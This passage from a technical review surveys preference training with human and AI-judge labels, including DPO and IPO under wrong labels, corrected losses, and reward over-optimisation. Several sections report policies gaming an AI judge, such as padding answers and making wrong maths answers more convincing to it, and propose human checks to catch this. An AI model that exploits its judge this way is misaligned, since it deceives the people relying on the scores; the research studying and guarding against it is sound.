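NAOD also needs a lot of earlier data. The team used 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels to learn how the judge differs from people, and 128 more for the initial estimates. The budgets exclude all of these. In a simulation, NAOD did worse than Target-info when the earlier sample was a quarter or half the size of the new one, about equally well when the samples were the same size, and better when the earlier sample was twice as large.

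The advantage on Chatbot Arena also shrank as the judge labelled more pairs. With 512 human labels and 1,024 judge labels, the difference between NAOD and Target-info was small enough to be due to chance. The developer in the running example has about as many human labels and more than nine times as many judge labels, so NAOD would probably add little. AI labels are also cheap enough for the developer to have the judge label every pair.

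### Random choice is hard to beat

Developers can also choose which pairs to label during training, as the policy writes new answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO, which trains the policy on labels for its own latest answers. The active method picked the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implicit scores. The random method picked the same number of pairs.

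The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's on prompts that tested harmlessness. Skywork is the reward model from Liu and colleagues' project.

| Judge | Policy | Random choice | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork | Gemma 2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
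| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Active choice was not clearly ahead in any of these cases, and it took about 20 times as long per round of labelling and training. Oh and colleagues suggest that the policy's own answers were already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

Active choice did seem to help when training was prone to collapse. With Beaver, a reward model for safety, Gemma's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under random choice and stayed level under active choice. The averages come from three seeds, and the random-choice runs varied so much from one another that the gap could be due to chance. The damage did not show in the win rate. In one collapsed Gemma run, every sampled answer was empty by step 500, yet the judge still gave the policy a win rate above 70%.

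Reward models and GPT-5 models, not people, labelled the pairs in this study, and the same judges scored the trained policies. The experiments therefore show that active choice added little when an AI judge provided all the labels. They did not test whether people should check random pairs or suspect ones when the rest of the pool keeps its AI labels. The extra computing time would also matter less if each label cost a dollar or more. Direct evidence with human labels is scarce, partly because of that price. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which compares a range of selection methods, also uses an AI judge to allow controlled comparisons at scale.

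### Keeping a random sample aside

Whatever rule the developer uses, the selected pairs misrepresent how accurate the judge is overall. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs look suspect, and the judge is wrong on 400 of them. It is also wrong on 1,600 of the other 9,000, so its overall error rate is 20%. If people label 500 of the suspect pairs, they will find an error rate of about 40%. A developer who subtracted the errors found in those 500 pairs from the training loss would apply the wrong correction to the other 9,000.

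Weights can fix this if every pair has some chance of selection. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives uncertain cases a higher chance of being labelled, then weights each label by the inverse of that chance. Suppose people label 250 suspect pairs and 250 others, all drawn at random within their group. They will find about 100 errors among the suspect pairs and 44 among the others, an unweighted error rate of 29%. Each labelled suspect pair represents 4 pairs and each of the other labelled pairs represents 36, so the weighted total is about 2,000 errors in 10,000 pairs, which is the correct 20%. If people had labelled only suspect pairs, no weighting could have recovered the error rate on the rest.

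This design finds more mistakes than a random sample but measures the overall error rate less precisely. Its margin of error is about 4.3 points, compared with 3.5 for 500 random pairs, because only 250 labels cover the 9,000 ordinary pairs. A design meant for measurement would put far fewer labels on the suspect group. Even then, the gain depends on how well the developer can predict the judge's errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy. *Metric Match* (2026) takes another approach to measurement, running several AI judges on the same texts and using their scores to choose which texts people should label.

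Weights that correct a measurement may not help training. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) found that these weights improved simple models such as linear regression but could be useless or harmful when training neural networks.

The simplest solution is to use separate samples for measuring and for correcting. In the running example, the developer could keep the original 500 random pairs out of training and use them to measure the judge, then use the 500 new labels for targeted corrections. If the developer can get only 500 labels in total, a random sample is the safer choice, because the developer can't tell from targeted labels alone whether the targeting worked.

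## Whether mixed labels make a training run steadier

Within one round of training, two kinds of stability matter: repeated runs should give similar results, and no run should collapse partway through. Stable training can still produce poor policies. A developer could train on the pooled 10,000 pairs ten times and get ten nearly identical policies that all pad their answers.

### How much repeated runs differ anyway

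A developer needs to know how much runs normally differ to tell whether mixing steadies training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports this variation for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on AI labels. The team trained with each method five times, changing only the random seed. They averaged each policy's scores on four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and scored the reward model on a separate benchmark. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length.

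| | Average gain from training | Spread between seeds (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| IPO | 0.106 | 0.011 |
| SimPO | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| Reward model | 0.298 | 0.011 |

A DPO policy's score thus typically varies by about 0.3 percentage points, and the seed may not be the cause. Five DPO runs with the same seed had a spread of 0.004, which the team attributes to effects such as rounding differences between processors. The seed did affect the reward model, whose spread fell from 0.011 to 0.004 when the seed stayed the same.

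As a share of the gain, the spreads for IPO and DPO were similar, at 10% and 9%. IPO's absolute spread was larger, but it also changed the model about three times as much. The reward model was much less steady on the part of its benchmark that tests how it handles very similar answers, where the spread was 0.072.

Five runs per label source can reveal a small difference in average score, of about 0.004 with DPO's spread. They are much worse at revealing a difference in steadiness. If scores follow a bell curve, one source's observed spread has to be several times the other's before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

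| Runs per label source | Ratio of spreads needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.6 |

Banerjee and colleagues trained each of their mixtures only twice, so their results can't show which label source is steadier.

Changing the seed also leaves the labels the same, so the spread between seeds doesn't reflect the variation from which pairs people happened to label. If the developer repeated the whole running example with new random pairs and new labels, the pool's preference for longer answers would typically vary by only 0.5 percentage points, around an average of about 69%. The corrected estimate would vary by about 2 points, but around people's true preference. The pool varies less because it has so many AI labels, but the bias in those labels moves its average away from people's true preference.

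### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers would need to vary only the source of the labels. They could take 10,000 prompts with two answers each and have both people and an AI judge label every pair. This would give three training sets with the same prompts and answers: one with human labels, one with AI labels and one with a mixture.

They would then train at least 20 policies on each set, changing only the seed. A further group of runs could each use a new random mixture, to include the variation that comes from which pairs keep their human labels. People would compare the policies' answers at several points in each run without knowing which labels each policy had learned from. The researchers would publish the spread and the number of collapsed runs as well as the average.

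Human evaluation would be the expensive part. The DPO policies in *ActiveUltraFeedback* had a spread of 0.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval. A win rate from 200 human comparisons has a standard error of about 3.5 points, too large to detect a difference that small. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 2,500 comparisons per policy, or 150,000 for 60 policies. At Banerjee and colleagues' price of $1.30 per human label, evaluating the finished policies alone would cost $195,000.

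No published study seems to have run this experiment, although the literature is large and one may exist. Two studies cover parts of it. Pham and colleagues trained image models on human labels and on mixed labels for the same pairs, but not on AI labels alone. A model scored the images.

They also say that their corrected loss, DeDPO, improves "training stability". One of their tests increased the training set from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs, a quarter of them with human labels. Scores ranged from 21.70 to 21.79 with plain mixing and from 21.85 to 21.91 with DeDPO. DeDPO scored higher at every size, but its scores varied only slightly less. The test also measures sensitivity to training set size, not the spread between repeated runs.

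In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained some policies on human labels and others on machine labels, using pairs from the same dataset. They did not mix the two kinds of label. They also give only one result for each policy, so their study can't show how much repeated runs differ. It does offer evidence on how DPO and IPO respond to wrong labels.

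### Wrong labels under DPO and IPO

DPO always pushes the labelled winner further ahead, whereas IPO aims for a fixed lead. Let $\Delta$ be the lead, in implicit score, of the answer that the label favours. For a fixed dataset, IPO's loss on one pair is, apart from a constant factor,

$$\left(\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Training raises the preferred answer's lead to half a point and pulls it back if it goes further, so a wrong label on its own can put a padded answer only half a point ahead. With DPO, the gap keeps growing if training repeats the pair often enough.

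However, IPO limits only the target, not the push towards it. If the padded answer starts two points behind, a wrong label pushes five times as hard as it would if the scores were equal. Under DPO, it would push less than twice as hard.

IPO also learns a judge's systematic bias. If a share $t$ of the labels favours the longer answer, that answer's lead settles at $t - 0.5$. In the running example, people favour the longer answer 58% of the time and the judge does so 70% of the time, so the lead is 0.08 points with people's labels and 0.20 with the judge's. With DPO, the leads are 0.32 and 0.85. Under either method, training on the judge's labels rewards length roughly 2.5 times as much as training on people's labels.

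Galatolo and Beloucif tested both methods with very noisy labels. They used 500 labelled pairs to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, and had it label up to 50,000 pairs. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF set, the probe matched the human labels only about 60% of the time. An AI judge then compared policies trained on the probe's labels with policies trained on 50,000 human labels. The table shows how often the probe-trained policy won and lost; the rest were ties.

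| Policy | DPO: won / lost | IPO: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 32% / 66% | 85% / 14% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24% / 67% | 21% / 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% / 61% | 34% / 45% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% / 63% | 61% / 7% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 17% / 63% | 23% / 36% |

Every DPO policy did worse when trained on the probe's labels than on human labels, but three of the five IPO policies did better. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noise. But making two-fifths of the labels wrong shouldn't improve a policy, so the IPO runs on human labels may have gone badly.

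Their results with random labels support this explanation. On two other datasets, Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO policies trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels in all ten comparisons. Random labels largely cancel out under IPO, because $t = 0.5$ sets the target lead to zero and keeps the policy near its starting point. Training on more informative labels therefore seems to have harmed the IPO policies. Both methods used the same learning rate and $\beta$, which may have suited DPO better.

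A small human evaluation makes the result harder to interpret. Four people judged 250 pairs of answers, about 40 for each comparison. For Llama 3.2 3B trained with IPO, the human judges preferred the probe-trained policy by 76% to 19%, whereas the AI judge had preferred the human-trained policy by 45% to 34%. Galatolo and Beloucif describe the human and automated results as consistent, which is true for DPO but not for this comparison.

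Noisy labels don't always make collapse more likely, either. The smallest policy, Qwen 3 0.6B, sometimes produced degenerate text. It did so more often on the probe's labels when trained with DPO, but more often on the human labels when trained with IPO.

Developers can also make DPO less sensitive to wrong labels through label smoothing, which treats every label as less than certain. Galatolo and Beloucif tried this on Qwen 3 0.6B with a smoothing value of 0.4, so each label counted as a 60% preference, the same limit that Bai and colleagues found helpful for Anthropic's assistant. The probe-trained policy then lost 33% of its comparisons with the human-trained one, down from 63%. Its wins rose only from 17% to 25%, while ties rose from 20% to 43%. Smoothing seems mainly to have reduced the damage from wrong labels, perhaps by keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

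### A hybrid method without human preference labels

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a "hybrid" method that held up better during training than basic AI feedback. "Hybrid" means that the AI judge follows different labelling procedures for different types of prompt. People supplied no preference labels for the training set, so the result doesn't support mixing human and AI labels.

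The judge was GPT-3.5 and the policy was a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, both now old. In the basic version, the judge compared answers to 18,500 prompts in the same way for every type of prompt. It often rewarded detail and style over correctness. Its labels were right on only 56% of the maths pairs and 48% of the multiple-choice pairs that people checked.

The hybrid version gave the judge the correct answers to these questions. The judge first checked each candidate's final answer and ranked correct candidates above wrong ones. It then compared the reasoning of the correct candidates, but did not rank the wrong ones against each other. Accuracy rose to 80% on maths and 82% on multiple choice. Li and colleagues also added 1,000 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a safe rewrite.

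Human evaluators then compared the trained policies with the starting model on 240 prompts and marked whether each answer met the prompt's basic requirements.

| | Satisfactory answers | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | |
| Basic, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Basic, middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Basic, late | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Hybrid, middle | 65.0% | 56.9% |

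Basic AI feedback made answers more appealing but less often satisfactory. When a user asked for the next line of a Chinese poem, for example, the starting model gave only the line, while the policy trained on basic feedback added a long, inaccurate explanation of the poem.

The average benchmark score also fell with basic feedback, from 47.3 at the start of the run to 39.4 after 360 steps, while with the hybrid method it was still 47.3. With longer training, both policies got worse even as the reward model's scores rose, so better labels seem to have delayed over-optimisation but not prevented it.

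The human results are less certain than the benchmark gap. The hybrid policy gave only five more satisfactory answers than the starting model. It gave 16 more than the basic policy, a gap of 6.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of up to about 9 points. Li and colleagues describe only one run of each method, so we can't tell from the study how much results vary between runs.

It is also unclear which change helped. Coding scores held up for longer, even though the judge labelled coding prompts as before. The maths labels were more accurate, but maths scores didn't improve. Li and colleagues tested a version without the extra harmful prompts but reported only its best scores, which don't show how well it held up during training.

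The correct answers are a kind of reference, and people may have written some of them. The study therefore supports giving a judge reference answers for questions with one right answer, but it doesn't test whether human preference labels make training steadier.

### When a correction unsettles training

Using human labels to correct the judge can itself make training less steady. In the DDPO loss from Xia and colleagues, the correction comes entirely from shared pairs on which the judge and a person disagree. Let $\Delta$ now be the lead, in implicit score, of the answer that the judge chose. The following derivation isn't from their paper, but it needs only their definition of the loss:

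$$\ell(\hat z) = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \ell(z) = -\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

$$\ell(\hat z) - \ell(z) = \log\frac{\sigma(-\Delta)}{\sigma(\Delta)} = -\Delta$$

$$-\frac{w}{n}\big[\ell(\hat z) - \ell(z)\big] = \frac{w}{n}\,\Delta$$

The last line is the pair's total contribution to the loss. It is linear in $\Delta$, so training can lower it without limit by pushing the judge's choice further behind the other response, whereas an ordinary DPO loss can't fall below zero.

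The weight of a disagreement also never falls. In the running example, the 100 disagreements have a combined weight of $100/500 = 0.2$ throughout training. The AI-labelled pairs have a combined weight of 0.5 at the start, but this falls to 0.12 once the policy leads by two points on all of them, so the corrections then outweigh the labels they are meant to correct.

A policy that could detect only length would be safe, because all pairs would share one lead, which settles at 0.41 points. But a language model can memorise individual pairs, so it can keep making the judge's choice less likely on each of the 100 disagreements without changing much on the other pairs. The probability of the answer people preferred can't rise above 1, so eventually the loss falls only because the other answer becomes less likely. This teaches the policy to avoid that answer, but not what to write instead.

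Single training steps can be erratic too. In the running example, with Pham and colleagues' altered labels of −19 and 20, each disagreement at first affects the model's update 39 times as much as an ordinary pair. If the developer draws batches of 32 pairs at random, about 72% of batches contain no disagreement. In the others, a single disagreement outweighs all the ordinary pairs combined.

The developer could make the steps more even by filling half of each batch with shared pairs and reducing their weights to compensate. But one pass through the 9,500 AI-labelled pairs would then repeat each shared pair 19 times, and the policy would be more likely to memorise them.

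The simplest way to limit the damage is to **clip** the altered labels to between 0 and 1, but this turns −19 into 0 and 20 into 1. Those are the original human labels, so the developer is back to plain pooling. Clipping the size of each training step prevents sudden jumps, but it still lets the loss fall without limit and mainly weakens the steps that contain a correction.

It is better to limit the lead itself, for example by no longer pushing the scores apart once the judge's choice is two points behind. This gives the loss a lower bound, although a low limit leaves some of the judge's bias in place. Li and colleagues' reward model similarly kept all its scores between −10 and 10, so training such a model with a corrected loss could not produce a gap of more than 20 points.

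**Regularisation** adds a penalty for large leads. DPO's $\beta$ can't do this job here, because it only rescales $\Delta$. If the developer adds $\frac{\kappa}{2}\Delta^2$, averaged over the shared pairs, the push on a disagreement stops at

$$\Delta = -\frac{w}{\kappa}$$

With $w = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the judge's choice ends up two points behind. A larger $\kappa$ stops the push earlier but also weakens preferences that the policy has learned correctly.

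Switching to IPO's squared loss helps less than its fixed target suggests. The difference between the losses for the two labels is $(\Delta - \frac{1}{2})^2 - (\Delta + \frac{1}{2})^2 = -2\Delta$, which is also linear. In Pham and colleagues' arrangement, a small squared term remains and gives the loss a minimum. At that minimum, the judge's choice in the running example is 19.5 points behind, compared with IPO's usual margin of half a point. Xia and colleagues' DIPO uses a different correction, so this calculation doesn't apply to it.

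**Early stopping** ends training before the policy memorises the disagreements. The developer can set aside some human-labelled pairs and stop when the ordinary DPO loss on them begins to rise. The corrected training loss can't show when to stop, because it may keep falling as the policy gets worse. With 100 pairs set aside, measured agreement with people would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so small changes could be due to chance. Only 400 pairs would then be left for the correction.

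A loss without a lower bound doesn't always make training fail. Pham and colleagues trained one image model for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs on a set of 5,000 pairs, about 26 passes through the data. With a very low learning rate, the model scored as well as one trained on human labels alone. A quarter of the 5,000 pairs had human labels, so the altered labels were only −3 and 4. The running example has a much smaller human share, so its developer should track the leads on the shared pairs during training. If the leads keep growing while results on the held-out pairs stay flat, the policy is probably memorising the corrections.

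## Keeping the judge tied to human judgement as the model changes

The 500 shared pairs in the running example contain answers that the model wrote before training, but training changes what the model writes. If the judge rewards length, the policy may come to write answers three times as long as any in the shared pairs. Nobody has checked the judge on answers like these, so the policy's score can keep rising while people find its answers no better, or worse. This over-optimisation can happen even if the judge did well on the pairs that people checked.

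### How score and quality come apart

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure the effect carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so the team used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and had it label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs, optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

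Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ the later losses. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is about 4.5. At twice that distance it has fallen to 1.1, and at a distance of 12 it is back to roughly where it began. The smaller reward model's own score gives no warning, because it keeps rising.

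One of the causes Gao and colleagues describe is random error in the scores. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error that varies as much as quality does. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better. This error halves the apparent gain, but it can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

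A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model made training stop earlier on the same curve, without improving this trade-off. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. More labels did help, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. With similar models, 500 human labels alone would be too few to train a reward model.

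DPO over-optimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length in the training objective did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

### More labels help slowly

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much a larger set of labels helps. In their simplified model, the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average gain from optimisation is at most

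$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $D$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that an answer is relevant to a new prompt. Optimisation resembles picking the best of many random draws, where each doubling adds less than the one before. Once the labels are the limit, going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises this maximum by about 3% if $p$ is 1 and about 6% if $p$ is 0.01. In both cases, doubling the comparisons justifies increasing $D$ by only about 0.7.

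The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ explained 99% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80% for the square root of $M$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth was clearly slow. They selected or reweighted answers from the starting model rather than training a policy. Their labels were either correct or randomly noisy, so the results don't cover a judge with a systematic bias.

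### A judge that accepts more wrong answers

The gap between score and quality is easiest to see on problems with known answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on school maths problems. The model wrote several answers to each question and judged them itself. DPO then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou compared the trained model's final answers with the correct ones, which neither the judge nor the training process saw.

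After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the policy's answers, up from 72%, but still only about 20% were correct. Zhou used the original judge to assess wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. Since the judge was the same, the policy's wrong answers must have become more convincing to it. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, the gap between acceptance and correctness did not grow.

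Using several judges didn't prevent the problem. Zhou trained the policy against three judges from different model families, and an answer passed only if all three accepted it. The panel's false-positive rate still rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers than before.

When Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure, it accepted 72% of wrong answers, but when it had to write down its own answer before making the comparison, it accepted only 1.2%. Zhou then trained the policy with a stricter version of this judge, which solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only answers that matched its own. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, so its true false-positive rate is probably below 1%. This judge prevented false gains, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed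 about the same.

The judge can overstate the policy's accuracy by no more than the policy's error rate, so the limit is 80 points at 20% accuracy and 10 points at 90%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the policy's reasoning. When the policy could reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the judge overstated it by only 9 points. The effect also varied between runs. With a Gemma policy, the judge's pass rate rose in three of five runs, so one run without a rise doesn't show that a judge is safe to train against.

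No people judged answers in this study, and the fix works only where a judge can solve the problem and compare final answers. A request for a poem, for example, has no single answer for the judge to commit to. For preferences, a developer needs people to provide a check that training can't influence, as the hidden answers did here.

### A penalty that needs no human labels

Another approach is to steer the policy away from answers where the judge is likely to be wrong. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that small changes to an answer shouldn't greatly change its quality. If they greatly change its score, the score is probably wrong. The team therefore penalises steep changes in the expected score:

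$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

Here $J$ is the policy's expected score, $\phi$ its weights and $\gamma$ the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how quickly the score changes as the weights change. To apply the penalty, training calculates this gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and calculates it again. The difference between the two gradients indicates how to adjust the weights so that the score becomes less sensitive to changes in them. In one experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds taken to generate the answers.

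The table compares this method, on Qwen 2.5 policies, with the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the general-instruction tests, an AI judge compared each policy's answers with reference answers. In the maths tests, the reward came either from an AI judge that was given the correct answer or from an exact check.

| | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
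| General instructions, 0.5B policy: win rate | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| General instructions, 1.5B policy: win rate | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| General instructions, 3B policy: win rate | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, AI judge, 0.5B policy: accuracy | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths, AI judge, 1.5B policy: accuracy | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Maths, exact check, 0.5B policy: accuracy | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
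| Maths, exact check, 1.5B policy: accuracy | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The gradient penalty did best in every row. The effect was clearest for the 1.5B maths policy, which began at 37.5% accuracy and fell to 1.9% when trained against the AI judge without a penalty. With the gradient penalty it reached 67.8%, still 8 points below the result with the exact check, so the penalty reduced the harm from judge errors but didn't remove it.

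The method needs no human labels, but without them it can't detect every error. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour an answer that the judge consistently overrates if similar answers get similar scores, though they did not see this happen. A preference for longer answers might be such a case, because the score may rise gradually with length instead of peaking suddenly. In the running example, the penalty might slow the move towards padded answers, but it couldn't distinguish padding from useful detail. No people judged the policies, and the same AI judge supplied the preference labels and scored the general-instruction tests.

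The size of the gradient, which training already computes, can also serve as a warning sign. In one maths run, it rose as accuracy collapsed. A steady gradient does not prove that training is safe, though, since it would also be steady if the judge were consistently wrong.

### Fresh labels between rounds

Developers can also collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model between rounds. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If the policy covers the same total distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

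$$b\,d\log k$$

In the earlier example, with $d$ at 4.5, a second round adds about 1.2 points, a third 0.7 and a fourth 0.5. New labels reduce the losses from unfamiliar answers but don't affect the part of the gain lost to random error. The prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

Anthropic had already tried this with people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes repeated rounds in which crowdworkers compared answers from the latest models. The final reward model scored the later answers higher than the earlier ones, and crowdworkers compared the resulting assistants directly. But the model trained on fresh labels also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so that comparison alone can't show how much the fresh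 labels contributed. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) also used two rounds of human feedback, to train agents that followed instructions to build towers.

Recent tests that use real people between training rounds are hard to find. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) comes closest, but it again uses a gold reward model in place of people. The team trained a small policy for four rounds, with new labels on 1,000 prompts each round, and repeated most versions with eight seeds. Over-optimisation shrank each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

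Training each new reward model on the labels from every round worked far better than other ways of using the labels. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was also reliable, although it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from earlier ones often failed to recover from over-optimisation in the first rounds.

Unlike an AI judge's labels, the gold model's labels in these experiments are correct by definition. If the developer in the running example collects fresh labels only from the judge, the reward model will learn how the judge rates the new answers, including how much it overrates long ones. Fresh AI labels can therefore keep a reward model up to date with the judge, but only human labels can show whether the judge still agrees with people.

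### What theory says about repeated rounds

Mathematical work on "self-consuming" models, which learn from their own output, also supports adding outside data in each round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that produces $K$ candidates. A user picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. If each new model learns only from these picks, the average reward rises towards its maximum and the outputs stop varying in quality.

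A simple version with pairs of answers shows how a mild preference grows. Suppose a share $x$ of the model's answers are long, and whoever picks between a long and a short answer chooses the long one with probability $q$. The share of long answers among the picks is

$$x + (2q - 1)\,x(1 - x)$$

In the next table, half of the answers are long at the start, and the preferences are the ones from the running example. In the last column, the original answers make up two-thirds of each round's training data.

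| Who picks | Long answers after ten rounds, picks only | Long answers in the long run, with original answers |
|---|---|---|
| People ($q = 0.58$) | 84% | 52% |
| AI judge ($q = 0.70$) | 99% | 55% |

Without the original answers, even a mild human preference comes to dominate. Adding those answers prevents this, but some of the difference between the judge and people remains.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a more general version. If a share $s$ of the training data are picks and $s$ is below $1/K$, the model's KL divergence from the original data never exceeds

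$$\log\frac{1-s}{1-Ks}$$

With pairs and $s = 1/3$, the limit is about 0.69. The average reward also stays above its starting level. In an image experiment, the mix of subjects grew more uneven over time when the model learned only from its picks, but stayed roughly balanced when two-thirds of the data were real images.

Some of this carries over to preference training. In both cases, each round builds on the preferences that shaped the last, and Ferbach and colleagues show that repeatedly picking from many candidates is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that keeps weakening. But the "real data" in the theory are examples for the model to imitate, whereas a preference label only compares two answers, and the policy may have generated both. Human labels therefore don't hold the policy near its starting point as the real images did. The KL penalty or a supply of human-written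 answers comes closer to doing that.

The theory also assumes that whoever picks has the preferences that matter. When an AI judge picks, the proof shows that the model will come to satisfy the judge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested an extreme case in which some users picked images to mislead the model. It found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect the model.

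Finally, the theory assumes that preferences stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, where users gradually come to like what the model shows them. When the model trains only on outputs that users pick, a type of output with a large enough early lead takes over, and users' preferences shift to match it. With enough outside data, the model and its users reach the same outcome wherever they start. People who label a model's answers for months could change in a similar way, which would make their labels a less reliable check on the model.

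### A check after every round

A developer can check for over-optimisation with 300 human comparisons per round, which would cost $390 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per label.

1. Draw 300 prompts at random from those used for training, with a new draw each round.
2. Have the current policy and the starting model each answer every prompt.
3. Ask people which answer is better, without telling them which model wrote it or what the judge chose.
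4. Run the judge on the same pairs, in both orders.
5. Subtract the policy's win rate according to people from its win rate according to the judge.

Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both win rates should be about 50%, even if the judge favours longer responses. The gap between them grows as the policy learns to exploit that bias.

The margin of error is calculated the same way as for the judge's length gap before training. If the judge and people disagree on about 20% of the 300 pairs, the margin is about 5 points. The developer therefore can't distinguish a 3-point gap from no gap, and would need 1,200 pairs to halve the margin.

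The developer should choose a stopping threshold before seeing any results, because it is easy to explain away a bad result after weeks of training. Suppose a true gap of 5 points is acceptable but one of 15 is not. With 300 comparisons, a threshold of 10 points in the measured gap works well. If the true gap is 5 points, the check stops training by mistake about 3% of the time. If the true gap is 15, it stops training about 98% of the time. Over ten rounds of checks with a true gap of 5, the chance of at least one mistaken stop rises to about 23%.

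The results might look like this:

| Round | Only the judge prefers the policy | Only people prefer the policy | Win rate, judge | Win rate, people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 pairs | 27 pairs | 59% | 57% | 2 ± 5 points |
| 2 | 39 pairs | 24 pairs | 66% | 61% | 5 ± 5 points |
| 3 | 51 pairs | 15 pairs | 74% | 62% | 12 ± 5 points |

The third round crosses the threshold. It improves on the second round by 8 points according to the judge, but by one point according to people. The human estimate has a margin of error of about 8 points, so quality could have risen or fallen. The gap between the judge and people is measured more precisely because both assess the same pairs, so it can serve as a warning before a fall in quality becomes clear.

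The developer also needs a limit for quality itself, since the gap between the judge and people would stay small if both thought the policy was getting worse. One option is to stop if the human win rate falls by more than 8 points from one round to the next. This would miss a slow decline, so people should also compare each policy directly with the best earlier version before the developer releases it.

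### What to do when the gap is too large

The developer should first return to the policy from round 2, the last one that passed, then read the pairs where the judge and people disagreed. If the policy's answer is longer in 45 of the 51 pairs where only the judge preferred it, length is the likely cause. If most of the 51 pairs are answers to factual questions, the judge may need reference answers.

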